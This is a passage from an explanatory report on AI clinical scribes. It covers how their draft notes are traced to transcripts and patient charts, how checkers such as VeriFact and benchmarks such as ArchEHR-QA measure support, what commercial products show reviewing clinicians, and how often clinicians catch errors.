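Most of Claude Opus 5's claims had support somewhere in the guidelines, but the quotation it gave often supported only part of the claim. Similarly, a clinical note could state "She started lisinopril 10 mg daily five weeks ago" and quote the patient's exact words, "the new blood pressure tablet". The quotation is relevant but doesn't include the drug's name, dose or start date.

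Checkers also reject correct claims. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), only 44.7% to 50.6% of the claims the checker rejected were hallucinations. Two checkers agreed only moderately, with a chance-corrected score of 0.505 out of 1. Each verdict depended on five short passages, and the checker had to determine whether they concerned the right patients and whether an apparent contradiction was real. Conversations are shorter than guidelines, but they contain interruptions, vague references and corrections.

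Searching by similarity adds to the problem because a sentence and its opposite can use nearly the same words. In Abridge's example, where a patient corrects Prozac to Lexapro, both turns mention Prozac, so a search may return either one. The checker needs both turns to reach the right verdict.

### A citation doesn't reveal how the model wrote the sentence

A language model generates citations and explanations the same way it generates the rest of its text. Sarkar and colleagues cite research showing that models' explanations of their own reasoning are unreliable because they don't reflect the mechanism that produced the answer. A model that writes "denies chest pain" because the phrase is common in clinical notes might cite a turn in which the patient answered "no" to a different question.

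A checker can therefore establish only that the facts cited in a label support the conclusion, even though wording such as "Inferred from metformin and HbA1c monitoring" suggests that the model used those facts to reach it. That is usually enough for the clinician, because when the patient's words support a statement, it matters little whether the model based it on them or on a pattern learned in training.

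It also makes sense for a separate model to do the checking. Fatehi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check notes written by the two other models, because AI judges tend to favour their own output.

### Errors from before the note

A link to the transcript lets the clinician check only that the note matches the transcript. If speech recognition gets a dose wrong, the wrong dose will pass the check. If the software attributes a doctor's question to the patient, "Any chest pain? No" can become a denial the patient never made. A link to the audio is safer because the clinician can hear what was said and recognise who said it.

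Even the audio may not be enough if the visit involves an interpreter. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) wrote five scenarios in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter errors. Three native Spanish-speaking medical students played the patient, the clinician and the interpreter. The researchers ran the recordings through two commercial scribes in August 2025.

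One scribe carried 11 of the errors (55%) into its notes and the other carried 12 (60%). Errors in interpreting the patient reached the notes much more often (80% and 100%) than errors in interpreting the clinician (30% and 20%). There were only ten errors of each kind, so these rates are rough.

| What the person said | What the interpreter said | What the notes contained |
|---|---|---|
| Patient: his throat itches | His throat is burning | Burning in both |
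| Patient: three months ago | More than three months ago | Over three months in both |
| Patient: he coughs at night and wheezes | He coughs at night | Wheezing in one, only the cough in the other |
| Clinician: two tablets every six hours | Every four hours | Every six hours in both |
| Clinician: any black stools or bright red blood? | Any bright red blood? | Denial of both symptoms in both |

The error in the last row is especially hard to catch. The patient answered "no" to the only question he heard, which was about bright red blood. Both notes also recorded that he had no black stools. Black stools can be a sign of bleeding higher in the gut. A source link could lead to the doctor's full question in English and the patient's "no", and the statement would look well supported. To find the error, the checker would have to compare the English question with the Spanish one.

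With the dosing error, both notes correctly recorded the doctor's instruction, so Rabotin and colleagues counted the interpreter's error as not carried over. But the patient had heard "every four hours". A reader of the note would assume that the patient knew the right interval, and a link to the doctor's words would seem to confirm it.

The researchers classified some unsupported denials as interpreter errors that reached the notes, although they could also be called hallucinations. Without those cases, the rates fall to 45% and 55%. The researchers saw only the final notes, so they couldn't tell whether a scribe had failed to transcribe the Spanish or had transcribed it but used the English instead. The scribe that recovered the wheezing must have used the patient's own words or guessed correctly. A tracing system could make better use of the patient's words if it stored the original and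 the interpretation as separate passages and labelled the interpreter as a speaker. A transcript that assigns every turn to either a clinician or a patient, as HealthScribe's does, has no place for that information.

### Finding what the note leaves out

When a note omits a fact, there is no statement to label. The same eight AI judge designs that usually recognised added or altered statements did little better than chance on omissions, choosing the flawed note in only 50% to 63% of pairs. Fox and colleagues attribute this to the judges having nothing to compare with the transcript. Different wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt improvement did not make the judges usable on single notes.

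The researchers got better results when they instead had a model list the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then check whether each fact appeared in the note. This replaces the vague question of whether anything is missing with specific ones, such as whether the note mentions the clindamycin allergy.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it wrongly flagged |
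|---|---|---|
| Best scored judge without a list of facts | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps for listing and checking | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that does both, with extended reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best method missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission. Both list-based methods also failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, a checker may count a finding as present if the examination section omits it but the assessment refers to it.

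Software that automatically repairs omissions can introduce new unsupported statements. Hossain and colleagues compared each draft with concepts from the transcript. Their software treated a concept as missing if its name didn't appear in the draft and its similarity to every concept in the draft was below 0.80, where 1 is the closest match. A language model then received the missing concepts, with quotations, and added them to the note.

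In every test, the revised notes contained more of what the therapists had written, with gains of 1.7 to 7.1 percentage points when the team counted individual claims. But the transcript supported only 75% of the 4,703 claims that three models added in their revisions. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models fabricated the rest or the AI judge misjudged them. New sentences therefore need the same checks as the original draft. A safer option is to show the clinician possible omissions in a separate list. *ASCRIBE*'s output already includes one, with a reason and transcript passages for each missing fact.

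### How much of a clinician's note did anyone say aloud?

Software can't trace a statement to the conversation if the information never came up there. In Hossain and colleagues' rehabilitation study, the transcript entailed only 387 of the 862 claims (45%) in the therapists' notes.

That is the majority verdict of the five AI judges. All five accepted only 156 claims (18%). A claim could also count as entailed if it followed from the conversation without anyone having said it, so the share that the therapists or patients actually stated may be lower.

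Rehabilitation is probably a hard case because therapists observe much that they have little reason to say aloud. The sessions averaged 2,189 words and the notes only 163, so the therapists also left out most of what they heard. On the simulated general medical visits in ACI-Bench, AI drafts contained 77% to 84% of the claims in the reference notes, compared with 17% to 43% in rehabilitation. Hossain and colleagues attribute much of the difference to ACI-Bench notes containing little that wasn't said in the conversation. If they are right, tracing statements to the transcript should work better for a typical GP visit than for physiotherapy or a psychiatric examination that depends on what the doctor sees.

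The AI drafts nevertheless matched some of the therapists' unspoken observations. One model's drafts included 17% of the claims that the transcript did not entail, but only 8% of those that all five judges had rejected. Some of these matches may reflect errors by the judges, and others may be good guesses. A reviewer who knew the patient would find nothing wrong with a good guess, but the software should still not label it as transcribed.

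Some of the missing information is in the chart, which needs its own tracing method. The scribe can ask the clinician for the rest. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes software that compares the draft with the transcript and asks the clinician one question about an important missing fact. The software starts with a broad question if a whole section is missing, and asks nothing if no answer would improve the note. If a therapist replies that the patient walked 30 metres with a frame, the scribe can record that accurately and cite the therapist as the source.

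## How are statements traced when the source is the patient's chart?

A patient's chart is written over years by many people who may never have spoken to each other, whereas a transcript covers one visit. A tool that summarises a chart therefore has to choose between conflicting entries, and a source link has to show which one it used.

Suppose the woman with the cough switches from lisinopril to losartan, another blood pressure drug, and her medication list changes that day. Four older notes still list her as taking lisinopril, and two later ones repeat the sentence because clinicians copied an earlier note without updating it. A summary that lists lisinopril as a current drug could link to any of the six notes and match the linked sentence, but it would still be wrong. Choosing the newest note wouldn't help, because it may be one of the copies. A reader could also mistake the six notes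 for six separate confirmations, when all of them may come from one entry, which could itself come from an AI draft.

Language models make mistakes of this kind even when they only reword a record. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had models rephrase on the order of a million clinical notes. Most errors came from misreading the clinical context, and the others included confusion about time. Rephrasing in small chunks preserved more detail but made the results less accurate, because the model processed each chunk without the surrounding text. Software that splits up a chart to search it faces the same trade-off.

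### How VeriFact checks a summary

The best-documented checker for charts is VeriFact, which Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built at Stanford. It follows the split, search and judge method that other checkers apply to transcripts, with some additions for charts:

1. It splits the summary into statements, which can be whole sentences or single claims.
2. It splits every note in the chart in the same way and stores the pieces as "facts", each with its date, the type of note and the type of author.
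3. For each statement, it searches for facts with similar meaning or wording, removes exact duplicates and keeps up to 50.
4. A language model compares the statement with those facts, gives a verdict and explains it.

The verdict is "Supported" if the facts fully support the statement, "Not Supported" if they contradict it or support only part of it, and "Not Addressed" if they don't mention it.

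Chung and colleagues illustrate this with a 77-year-old man who had an infected bile duct. An AI-written summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for his intubation. According to the nursing notes, the staff had intubated him for a procedure and removed the tube shortly afterwards. VeriFact marked the claim "Not Supported". He did have septic shock and was on a ventilator, so separate links for those two facts would have looked correct. The error was the causal connection the model had inferred between them.

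The same summary shows that the two negative verdicts are easily confused. VeriFact found no mention of vomiting or of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, but it marked the vomiting claim "Not Addressed" and the cardiomyopathy claim "Not Supported". Either condition could still appear in the chart, because the model receives only the facts that the search returns. The number of facts retrieved affected accuracy more than any other setting. Raising it from 5 to 50 changed many verdicts, usually towards the clinicians' view, and accuracy was still improving at 50.

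VeriFact can also mark a conclusion as "Supported" when no single note states it, if the model rates it a fair interpretation of several notes. Labeling a statement as inferred or transcribed would therefore need a further check.

### Is 93.2% better than a clinician?

To test VeriFact, the researchers used records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two summaries of the same hospital stay, one by a clinician and one by a language model. Three clinicians judged each statement against the chart, and the majority verdict became the reference. There were 13,290 statements in the preprint and 13,070 in the final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), released in August. The first round of judging took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per verdict, which is why there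 is interest in automating it.

In the journal version, VeriFact's best configuration agreed with the clinicians on 93.2% of statements from AI-written summaries (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 94.0%), Fox and colleagues report. HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) compares this with the highest agreement among the clinicians, 88.5%, and reports the researchers' view that AI checking can be more consistent than manual review.

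That comparison favours the software, because the two percentages measure different things. The 88.5% is how often two individual clinicians agreed with each other, whereas VeriFact's score is how often it matched the majority of three. If three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. Leaving aside the few statements on which all three differed:

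one clinician's match with the majority ≈ (1 + agreement between pairs) ÷ 2

The preprint, where VeriFact's best result was 92.7%, gives enough detail to apply this to the AI-written summaries.

| Type of statement | Two clinicians with each other | One clinician with the majority (estimate) | VeriFact with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | 94% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92% | 92.7% |

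The estimates somewhat favor the clinicians, since each clinician's own vote helped form the majority. VeriFact therefore seems about as good as a typical clinician at judging sentences and perhaps slightly worse at judging single claims. That is still impressive for software that uses a 2024 language model, Llama 3.1 70B, and stronger models may do better.

As with Augnito's judge, high overall agreement means less when most statements are true. VeriFact marked 27 of the 30 claims in the bile duct summary "Supported". If those labels were right, a checker that approved every claim would have scored 90%.

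Clinicians agreed much less about the statements that matter most to a reviewer. At least one of the three marked 3,402 statements "Not Supported", and pairs of clinicians agreed on these only about a third of the time. All three gave different verdicts on 478 statements. Together, these figures imply that all three chose "Not Supported" for fewer than a tenth of the 3,402. Some of the disagreement is only about which negative label to use, but it leaves no firm standard for measuring how well a checker finds errors.

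### A checker that believes the chart

VeriFact treats everything in the chart as true. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that charts contain misdiagnoses and outdated copied text, and that an error can remain in old notes after a clinician has corrected it in a newer one. VeriFact can retrieve the old note and use it to verify a statement that repeats the error. Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve this, because a copied sentence with one changed word is not an exact duplicate.

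The model seems to have made little use of dates, though they could help. The researchers tried listing the retrieved facts by relevance, by date and by time before discharge, and no format was clearly better. In the losartan example, a checker would have to work out that a change of prescription makes earlier entries obsolete, and it may not do so even with a date beside each entry. Restricting the search to the current hospital stay would exclude many old entries, but it lowered agreement with the clinicians, presumably because older notes also contain facts that are still true.

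A database query suits some facts better than a search for similar sentences. *DOSSIER* (2024) describes a system that turns a claim into a query on the record's structured tables. The system gives the language model the medical terms in the claim and the layout of the database, but never the patient's records. A physician who can't read the query can still scan the rows it returns. A query could find which blood pressure drugs were active on a given day without using the six old notes. A query can't help with facts that exist only in free text, and it will repeat any mistake in the table.

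*Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) looks for unsupported wording by running an existing summary through a language model and estimating how uncertain the model is about each word. One of the most consistent signals was how much the source record changed the model's score for a word. This could help identify stock phrases, which a model may score as likely whether or not the record supports them. The method doesn't give the clinician a source passage to read, so it could supplement a source link but not replace one.

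Like other checkers of finished text, VeriFact can't find omissions. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* looks for them with a list of key facts, but here clinicians write the list, and several language models vote on whether the summary contains each fact. After correcting for chance, the models' verdicts agreed with those of a seven-physician panel 81% of the time, compared with 67% for a single expert. Because someone must write a list for each case, the method suits testing a product better than checking every summary.

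### Benchmarks for citing the record

VeriFact's score measures whether its verdicts are right. Pointing to the right sentence is a separate skill, and the main public test of it is ArchEHR-QA. The test pairs real questions from health forums with real patient records, as *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (2025) explains. Clinicians wrote answers that cite numbered sentences in the notes.

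The 2026 competition drew 198 entries from 43 teams, according to Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2026 Shared Task*. Two of its four tasks concern evidence. In one, the software has to find the smallest set of sentences needed to answer a question. In the other, it receives a finished answer and has to link each sentence to its support in the notes. The second task is closer to tracing a draft. Scores combine precision, the share of the software's choices that were right, with recall, the share of the right sentences that it found:

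F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Task | Test cases | Precision of the winner | Recall of the winner | F1 of the winner | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the evidence for a question | 47 | 60.2 | 67.6 | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Link a finished answer to the notes | 147 | 88.0 | 75.9 | 81.5 | 77.5 |

*Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in the first of these tasks, which ran GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, five times on each case and took a majority vote. Its precision rises from 60.2 to 77.8 if sentences that clinicians considered useful but not essential also count as correct, so much of the apparent error is disagreement about how much evidence an answer needs.

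*BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Jonker, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won the linking task by combining three models from Google and Anthropic. One inexpensive Google model scored 81.2 on its own, almost the same as the combination. About one in eight of the winning system's links was wrong, and it missed about a quarter of the links that clinicians had made. The team found that the system had trouble when several sentences jointly supported a claim. In one case, it cited the first sentence but missed a second that used different words.

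An inferred statement often rests on several sentences in this way, but the teams behind the leading systems discouraged their models from linking inferences to evidence. Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), who came fifth, told their model in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* that citing evidence for a conclusion that no single sentence states is an error. Majeedi and colleagues added a review step that removes "indirect or inferential connections". These rules make sense in a contest that rewards direct support, but a scribe that followed them would leave both its inferences and its fabrications without links.

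The benchmark is also easier in one respect than working from a real chart. It supplies a short excerpt from the notes, so the software doesn't have to search years of entries or decide which are out of date.

Some evaluations now treat citation as part of a summary's quality. The review *Artificial Authority* describes a nine-part scale for rating multi-document summaries, which includes whether the summary cites its sources. An AI judge using the scale agreed well with clinicians (0.82 out of 1) and took 22 seconds per summary, while a physician took about ten minutes. Such scores can help a hospital compare products but don't identify which citations a clinician should distrust.

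### When a scribe uses both the visit and the chart

A scribe with access to the chart has to guess less, but its draft then draws on two sources that may disagree. The studies described so far mostly test one source at a time.

Chung and colleagues' human-written summaries come closest to the mixed case. The people who wrote them could use ward notes, outpatient notes and bedside conversations that are missing from the dataset. On these summaries, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians on only about 79% of statements, even after the researchers merged the two negative verdicts. The clinicians also agreed less with each other. Chung and colleagues expect a similar drop when a clinician edits an AI draft and adds information from outside the record. A scribe that adds facts from the conversation would cause the same problem when its notes are checked against the chart alone.

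The cough example can show what a label would need to contain. Suppose that the medication list still has lisinopril 10 mg daily, but the patient tells the doctor, "I only take half a tablet, it makes me dizzy." The draft reads:

> Takes lisinopril 10 mg daily.

A chart-based checker would mark this as supported and link it to the medication list. A checker with only the transcript would probably flag it as a contradiction. Combining the two with a simple rule doesn't help. If support from either source is enough, the checker will approve both "takes 10 mg daily" and "takes half a tablet". If it requires support from both, it will reject most statements drawn from the chart, because patients seldom repeat what is in their records.

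The list and the patient could both be right, since the list records what a doctor prescribed and the patient describes what she takes. The draft wrongly used the prescription as evidence of her actual dose. If her blood pressure is still high, a doctor who believes that 10 mg has failed may raise the dose or add another drug, when she has been taking less than prescribed because of a side effect.

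Changing the draft to "takes lisinopril 5 mg daily" would introduce an inference. Half a tablet is 5 mg only if each tablet contains 10 mg. If the pharmacy supplied 5 mg tablets and told her to take two, half a tablet is 2.5 mg. A safer sentence would be "Prescribed lisinopril 10 mg daily; reports taking half a tablet because of dizziness." The label behind it would have to record the following:

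| Part of the label | Content |
|---|---|
| Prescribed dose | 10 mg daily, from the medication list, with the prescriber and the date of the entry |
| Dose taken | Half a tablet, from the patient, with the place in the recording |
| Conflict | The patient takes less than the prescribed dose |
| Possible inference | 5 mg daily, if each tablet contains 10 mg |
| Resolution | None until a clinician settles it, then who did so and on what basis |

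The entry's date also needs careful reading, because it shows when someone prescribed the drug, which may be long before anyone last asked the patient whether she was taking it.

No fixed ranking of the two sources would work for every fact. The patient usually knows best which medicines she takes, but the pharmacy has a record of the tablet strength. If she says she has no allergies but her chart describes a severe reaction to penicillin, replacing the older statement with the newer one could be dangerous. She may have forgotten the reaction, or a specialist may since have ruled out the allergy. The software can find both passages and show that they conflict, but the clinician has to ask her which is right.

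## What do commercial scribes show the clinician who reviews the draft?

According to their makers, five of the nine commercial scribes compared below link text in the draft to the passage meant to support it. Only one, Heidi Health's, has a documented feature that shows the clinician when a statement is a reasonable inference, and the clinician has to start that feature manually.

Most of the evidence comes from manuals and announcements, which describe what a feature does but rarely how often it is right. Independent comparisons add little on this point. Ha and colleagues, for example, did not compare source links.

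### Links to the conversation

Abridge calls its source links Linked Evidence. When the clinician selects text in the web editor, from a single word to a whole paragraph, the software highlights the corresponding passage in the transcript. Double-clicking that passage plays the recording.

The instructions don't cover inferences. If a note mentions diabetes because the patient takes metformin, selecting "diabetes" might highlight the discussion of metformin or nothing. In the first case, the clinician would have to notice for herself that nobody named the disease.

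AWS HealthScribe works differently because it supplies data to other software companies, which design the screen the clinician sees. According to AWS, every sentence in the summary comes with identifiers for the transcript segments it summarises. For the woman with the cough, part of the output might look like this:

```
"Summary": [
  {
    "sentence": "Dry cough for three weeks.",
    "EvidenceLinks": [ { "SegmentId": "turn-2" } ]
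  },
  {
    "sentence": "Cough is a side effect of the new
                 blood pressure tablet.",
    "EvidenceLinks": [ { "SegmentId": "turn-4" },
                       { "SegmentId": "turn-7" } ]
  }
]
```

This example is invented and simplified, and only `Summary`, `EvidenceLinks` and `SegmentId` are AWS's own names. The patient mentions the new tablet in turn 4, and the doctor suggests a different one in turn 7. The drug's name is missing because HealthScribe processes only audio and can't look it up in her chart.

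The two entries have the same form, even though the patient said the first sentence and nobody said the second. The clinician can't tell them apart by the number of links either, because a faithful summary can also combine several turns. The manual describes no field that marks whether a statement was transcribed or inferred. HealthScribe does return a confidence score for each word of the transcript, but that score applies to the speech recognition and not to inferences drawn from the transcript.

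AWS (2025) warns in its service card for HealthScribe that AI also generates the links, so they can be wrong. It recommends that customers show the links to clinicians but doesn't report how accurate they are. The closest figure is a combined score of 72% for the completeness and correctness of summaries, from a test of the 2023 version on scripted conversations.

### Drafts that also use the chart

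Amazon Connect Health, another AWS service, accepts up to 10 kilobytes of text about the patient before the visit, such as a medication list or earlier notes. According to AWS's *Ambient documentation*, the output links each generated statement to the transcript or to this background text. A note could therefore link the dose of lisinopril to the medication list and the length of the cough to the conversation.

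Ten kilobytes is roughly 1,500 words, much less than many charts contain, so the customer's software has to choose an extract. The extract is plain text, so a clinician who follows a link to "lisinopril 10 mg daily" would see who prescribed it and when only if the software had included those details.

Templates also affect how much the model has to make up. A customer can instruct Connect Health to write "INFORMATION NOT FOUND" when the visit doesn't supply information the template requires, which is close to what Roth and Ayers recommend. But the manual's sample template ends its list of symptoms with "All other systems negative unless noted above". If the model copies that line into a note, the note will rule out symptoms that nobody asked about, and the manual doesn't explain what evidence such a line would link to.

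Connect Health also writes a plain-language summary for the patient. It bases the summary on the finished note instead of the transcript, which AWS says keeps the two documents consistent. An inference in the note can therefore reach the patient as a fact, unless the clinician catches it in either document.

Suki added links to its notes in the summer of 2025. Its *Setting a New Standard for AI-Generated Clinical Notes* (2025) describes grounding every sentence in the transcript or the patient's record, and reports that 97% of Suki's notes are linked to supporting evidence. This is a percentage of notes, so it doesn't show what share of sentences had a link. MEDENT (2025), whose customers can use Suki within its software, told them that each line would now link to the transcript and that a note would take about 40 seconds to generate instead of 28.

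It is unclear how long a clinician can use these links. In July 2025, Suki wrote in a questionnaire for the American Psychiatric Association (2025) that it kept transcripts and audio for seven days and that users had no access to them. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, it wrote that clinicians could review and edit transcripts. Suki may have changed its policy when it introduced the links. If it still deletes transcripts after a week, the links will stop working then unless it stores the linked passages separately.

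Chart links matter most in hospitals, where much of the information comes from tests and monitors. *Ambience Healthcare Launches Chart-Aware Inpatient AI Suite* (Pennic, 2026) reports that, in Ambience's internal data, 70% of clinically important inpatient diagnoses left no trace in the audio. Ambience sells a hospital scribe that reads the chart, so it has a commercial reason to stress this. But if the figure is even roughly right, links to the transcript alone would leave most of those diagnoses without a source.

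Some of them will also be inferences. A chart may contain a sodium level of 128, well below normal, without anyone having written "hyponatraemia" (low sodium). A link to the laboratory result would let the clinician confirm the number, but she would still have to decide whether the diagnosis belonged in the note. Ambience Healthcare's *Expanding chart awareness across the Ambience intelligence platform* describes recommendations "grounded in chart evidence" but not how the clinician sees that evidence.

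### Products without documented sentence links

Microsoft's scribe, Dragon Copilot, marks AI-generated text by section. According to Microsoft's *The review workflow*, each AI-generated section has a blue background and a blue dot beside its heading, and both disappear when the clinician edits the section. Correcting one word in a ten-sentence assessment apparently removes the only sign that AI wrote the rest. The marking also doesn't distinguish a sentence reporting the patient's own words from one giving the model's diagnosis, because AI generated both.

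To check a statement, the clinician opens the note and the transcript side by side and finds the passage herself. The transcript labels each turn with its speaker and time, which helps. However, according to Microsoft's *Review the transcript*, the side-by-side view isn't available on mobile devices, and the transcript of a Spanish conversation is a single block of text that doesn't separate the speakers. A "no" in that block could be the patient's answer or part of the doctor's next question.

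Other parts of Dragon Copilot do cite sources. It answers clinicians' questions with citations, and its "Summarize evidence" command gathers support for the diagnoses in the assessment. Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper* says this support comes from the transcript and the draft note. Using the draft as evidence is risky because one inference can then support another. For example, if the software cited the sample note's unfounded "15 pack-years" to support a lung diagnosis, the evidence would look well documented.

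Dragon Copilot's version for nurses links values more closely to their source. It fills in flowsheets, the tables in which nurses record their assessments, and lets a nurse open the speech behind the values. According to Microsoft's *View your recording transcript (nursing)*, only the nurse who made the recording can see the transcript in the record system, and only during the current shift. In March 2026, the same page listed the limit as 48 hours. The nurse can also delete a transcript, and the software then updates the notes and summaries that drew on it.

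Epic released its scribe, AI Charting, in early February 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. Epic's announcement describes how AI Charting drafts notes and prepares orders, but doesn't mention source links. This is weak evidence that the product lacks them, since a launch announcement may not cover every feature. Epic is well placed to offer links to the chart because it also makes the record system that stores the chart.

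Nabla, another scribe company, lets the clinician choose the evidence. According to Nabla's *Adding encounter quotes to your note*, she highlights a passage in the transcript and adds it to the note under "Key quotes". This preserves the patient's exact words, but it takes effort, and she is unlikely to quote a passage in support of a statement she hasn't thought to question.

Nabla's documented safeguards act mostly before a clinician opens a draft. Nabla says it trained its speech recognition on 7,000 hours of medical visits, partly to stop the software from making up words. Its *Raising the bar for AI-powered clinical documentation* also describes comparing notes from a new version with those from the current one before release. In a sample score sheet, the new version won more often than it lost on reporting the patient's symptoms (41% against 23%), but lost more often on recording which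 symptoms were absent (6% against 13%). Tests like this can improve the average note, but a clinician can't use them to identify which sentences in a particular draft to doubt.

### Heidi's flag for inferences

Heidi Verify checks a finished note when the clinician presses a button. The software extracts "clinical entities" such as drugs, doses, symptoms and diagnoses, then compares each with the transcript and any background information. The check usually takes less than two minutes. An orange wavy underline marks each possible problem, and a panel shows its type and priority.

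One of the four types in Heidi Health's *Heidi Verify* is the "supported inference", defined as a reasonable clinical conclusion that nobody explicitly stated. Heidi tells clinicians that such statements aren't necessarily errors. The other types are content missing from the transcript, contradictions, and details that the note omits. The "supported inference" type is the closest any of the nine products comes to the labels Roth and Ayers want.

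Heidi is still beta testing the feature and offers it to only some customers on two of its plans. A clinician who doesn't press the button sees an unmarked draft. The manual describes a single style of underline for all issues, so an inference and a contradiction probably look the same in the note until the clinician opens the details.

Checking entities can also miss an inference that connects them. In "The cough is a side effect of lisinopril," the symptom and the drug both appear in the sources and could pass, but the manual's list of entity types has no category for the causal relationship between them. The software may still catch some of these claims, but the manual doesn't describe how.

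Heidi ranks problems by their possible effect on the patient. Issues with diagnoses and examination findings can be high priority, while an assumed age or gender is medium priority. The clinician can accept a suggested correction or delete unsupported text with one click, undo either change, and run the check again after editing. Heidi can highlight entities that pass the check in green, but this is off by default, so a reader can't tell whether the software verified an unhighlighted sentence or never extracted it.

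### The products side by side

In this table, "not stated" means that the companies' documentation discussed above doesn't cover the point. The product may still have the feature.

| Product | What it links | Inferred statements | Chart content | Unsupported text | How long links last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abridge | Any text the clinician selects | Not stated | Manual covers only the transcript | Software corrects it before review | Not stated |
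| AWS HealthScribe | Each summary sentence | No separate label described | None, audio only | Not stated | As long as the customer keeps the files |
| AWS Connect Health | Each generated statement | No separate label described | Link points to the transcript or the background text | Not stated | As long as the customer keeps the files |
| Microsoft Dragon Copilot | No sentence links described; colour marks AI-written sections | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Nurses' transcripts: current shift; otherwise not stated |
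| Epic AI Charting | Not stated | Not stated | Draws on the record; labels not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ambience Healthcare | "Source-backed" notes; unit not stated | Not stated | Draws on the chart; labels not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Nabla | Quotes the clinician adds by hand | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Suki | Each line or sentence | Not stated | Link points to the transcript or the record | Not stated | Not stated; transcripts kept seven days in July 2025 |
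| Heidi Health | Each clinical entity | Flags "supported inferences" on request | Separate links to the transcript and the background information | Flags it and may suggest a fix | Not stated |

AWS's two entries in the last column reflect where the data is stored. AWS says HealthScribe retains neither the audio nor its output. Connect Health writes its files to the customer's own storage. Abridge's entry on chart content may be out of date or incomplete, because in 2024 Abridge advertised Linked Evidence as connecting drafts to sources "across all input data", which would include the chart if the scribe had used it.

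### Correcting the draft before anyone sees it

Heidi shows the clinician a problem and lets her decide what to do about it. Abridge also checks its notes automatically, but acts on the result before she opens the draft. Abridge describes the process in its white paper on confabulation, its word for unsupported claims:

1. The scribe writes a first draft.
2. A separate model, which Abridge trained for this task, rates how well the available sources support each claim and writes out its reasoning.
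3. If it finds a claim unsupported, another system reviews the claim and the reasoning against the conversation and the patient's record. It then rewrites the claim, deletes it or dismisses the warning as a false alarm.
4. The clinician receives the result as her draft.

In the Prozac example, the system replaces the wrong drug with Lexapro. The clinician has one less error to find, and in this case not knowing about the change does no harm.

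The detector scored 97% on Abridge's own benchmark, against 82% for GPT-4o, but this result is now hard to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it. The white paper doesn't compare the detector with any newer model, so it doesn't show whether a specialised detector still has a large advantage, or any at all. Abridge also created some of the benchmark's unsupported claims by altering realistic ones, and these may be easier or harder to spot than a scribe's own mistakes.

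The 97% also covers only detection. Abridge doesn't report how often the next system repairs a claim correctly or deletes one that was true. A wrongly deleted statement would be hard to notice, because the draft would contain no text to select and no link to follow.

By the end of this process, Abridge's software has rated every claim it examined and recorded a reason for each rating. But neither the white paper nor the instructions for Linked Evidence describe showing these ratings to the clinician. A diabetes diagnosis that the software rated a reasonable inference could appear in the draft as plain text, just like a diagnosis the doctor spoke aloud. The white paper also doesn't specify which ratings trigger a correction, so a questionable inference might be deleted, changed or left as it was.

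There are sensible reasons to keep the ratings hidden. Clinicians may disagree with them, and marking every inferred phrase would clutter the note. A wrong "directly supported" label could also lead a clinician to skip a sentence she would otherwise have checked. Showing the ratings also wouldn't reveal the errors that the detector missed, since it would have rated those claims as supported.

Automatic correction can't replace a label for reasonable inferences, though, because they contain nothing the software can detect as an error. If the model infers that a doctor is changing a tablet because it caused a cough, that may be a reasonable inference but not her actual reason. Only she can confirm it, and without a label she has no reason to stop at the sentence.

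## Do source links and labels help clinicians catch errors?

In a few small experiments, source links and warnings helped readers catch errors, but most of those readers were patients or office workers. No published trial appears to have tested labels for inferred statements in scribe notes. The case for such labels therefore relies on indirect evidence, including how well clinicians review unmarked drafts.

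### Reviewing a draft without marks

Clinician review makes an AI scribe safe only if clinicians can spot its errors and take the time to look for them. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) found no published evidence on either point, because evaluations of scribes have mostly measured time, workload and burnout.

Studies of other tasks give a rough idea of how often clinicians catch errors. In a separate study by Biro's team, which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages with planted errors. They caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions. Two physicians judging whether a clinical text contained a mistake were right 81% and 69% of the time. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words caught between 42% and 92% of them.

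A clinician reviewing a scribe's draft has an advantage over these readers because she was at the visit. Her memory should help most with inferences, since she knows whether she made the diagnosis in the note. But she may be in a hurry, and by the evening she may have seen 20 other patients.

O'Kane and colleagues report that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors may have been easier to find than mistaken inferences, because a misheard word often looks out of place, whereas an inferred sentence usually fits the rest of the note.

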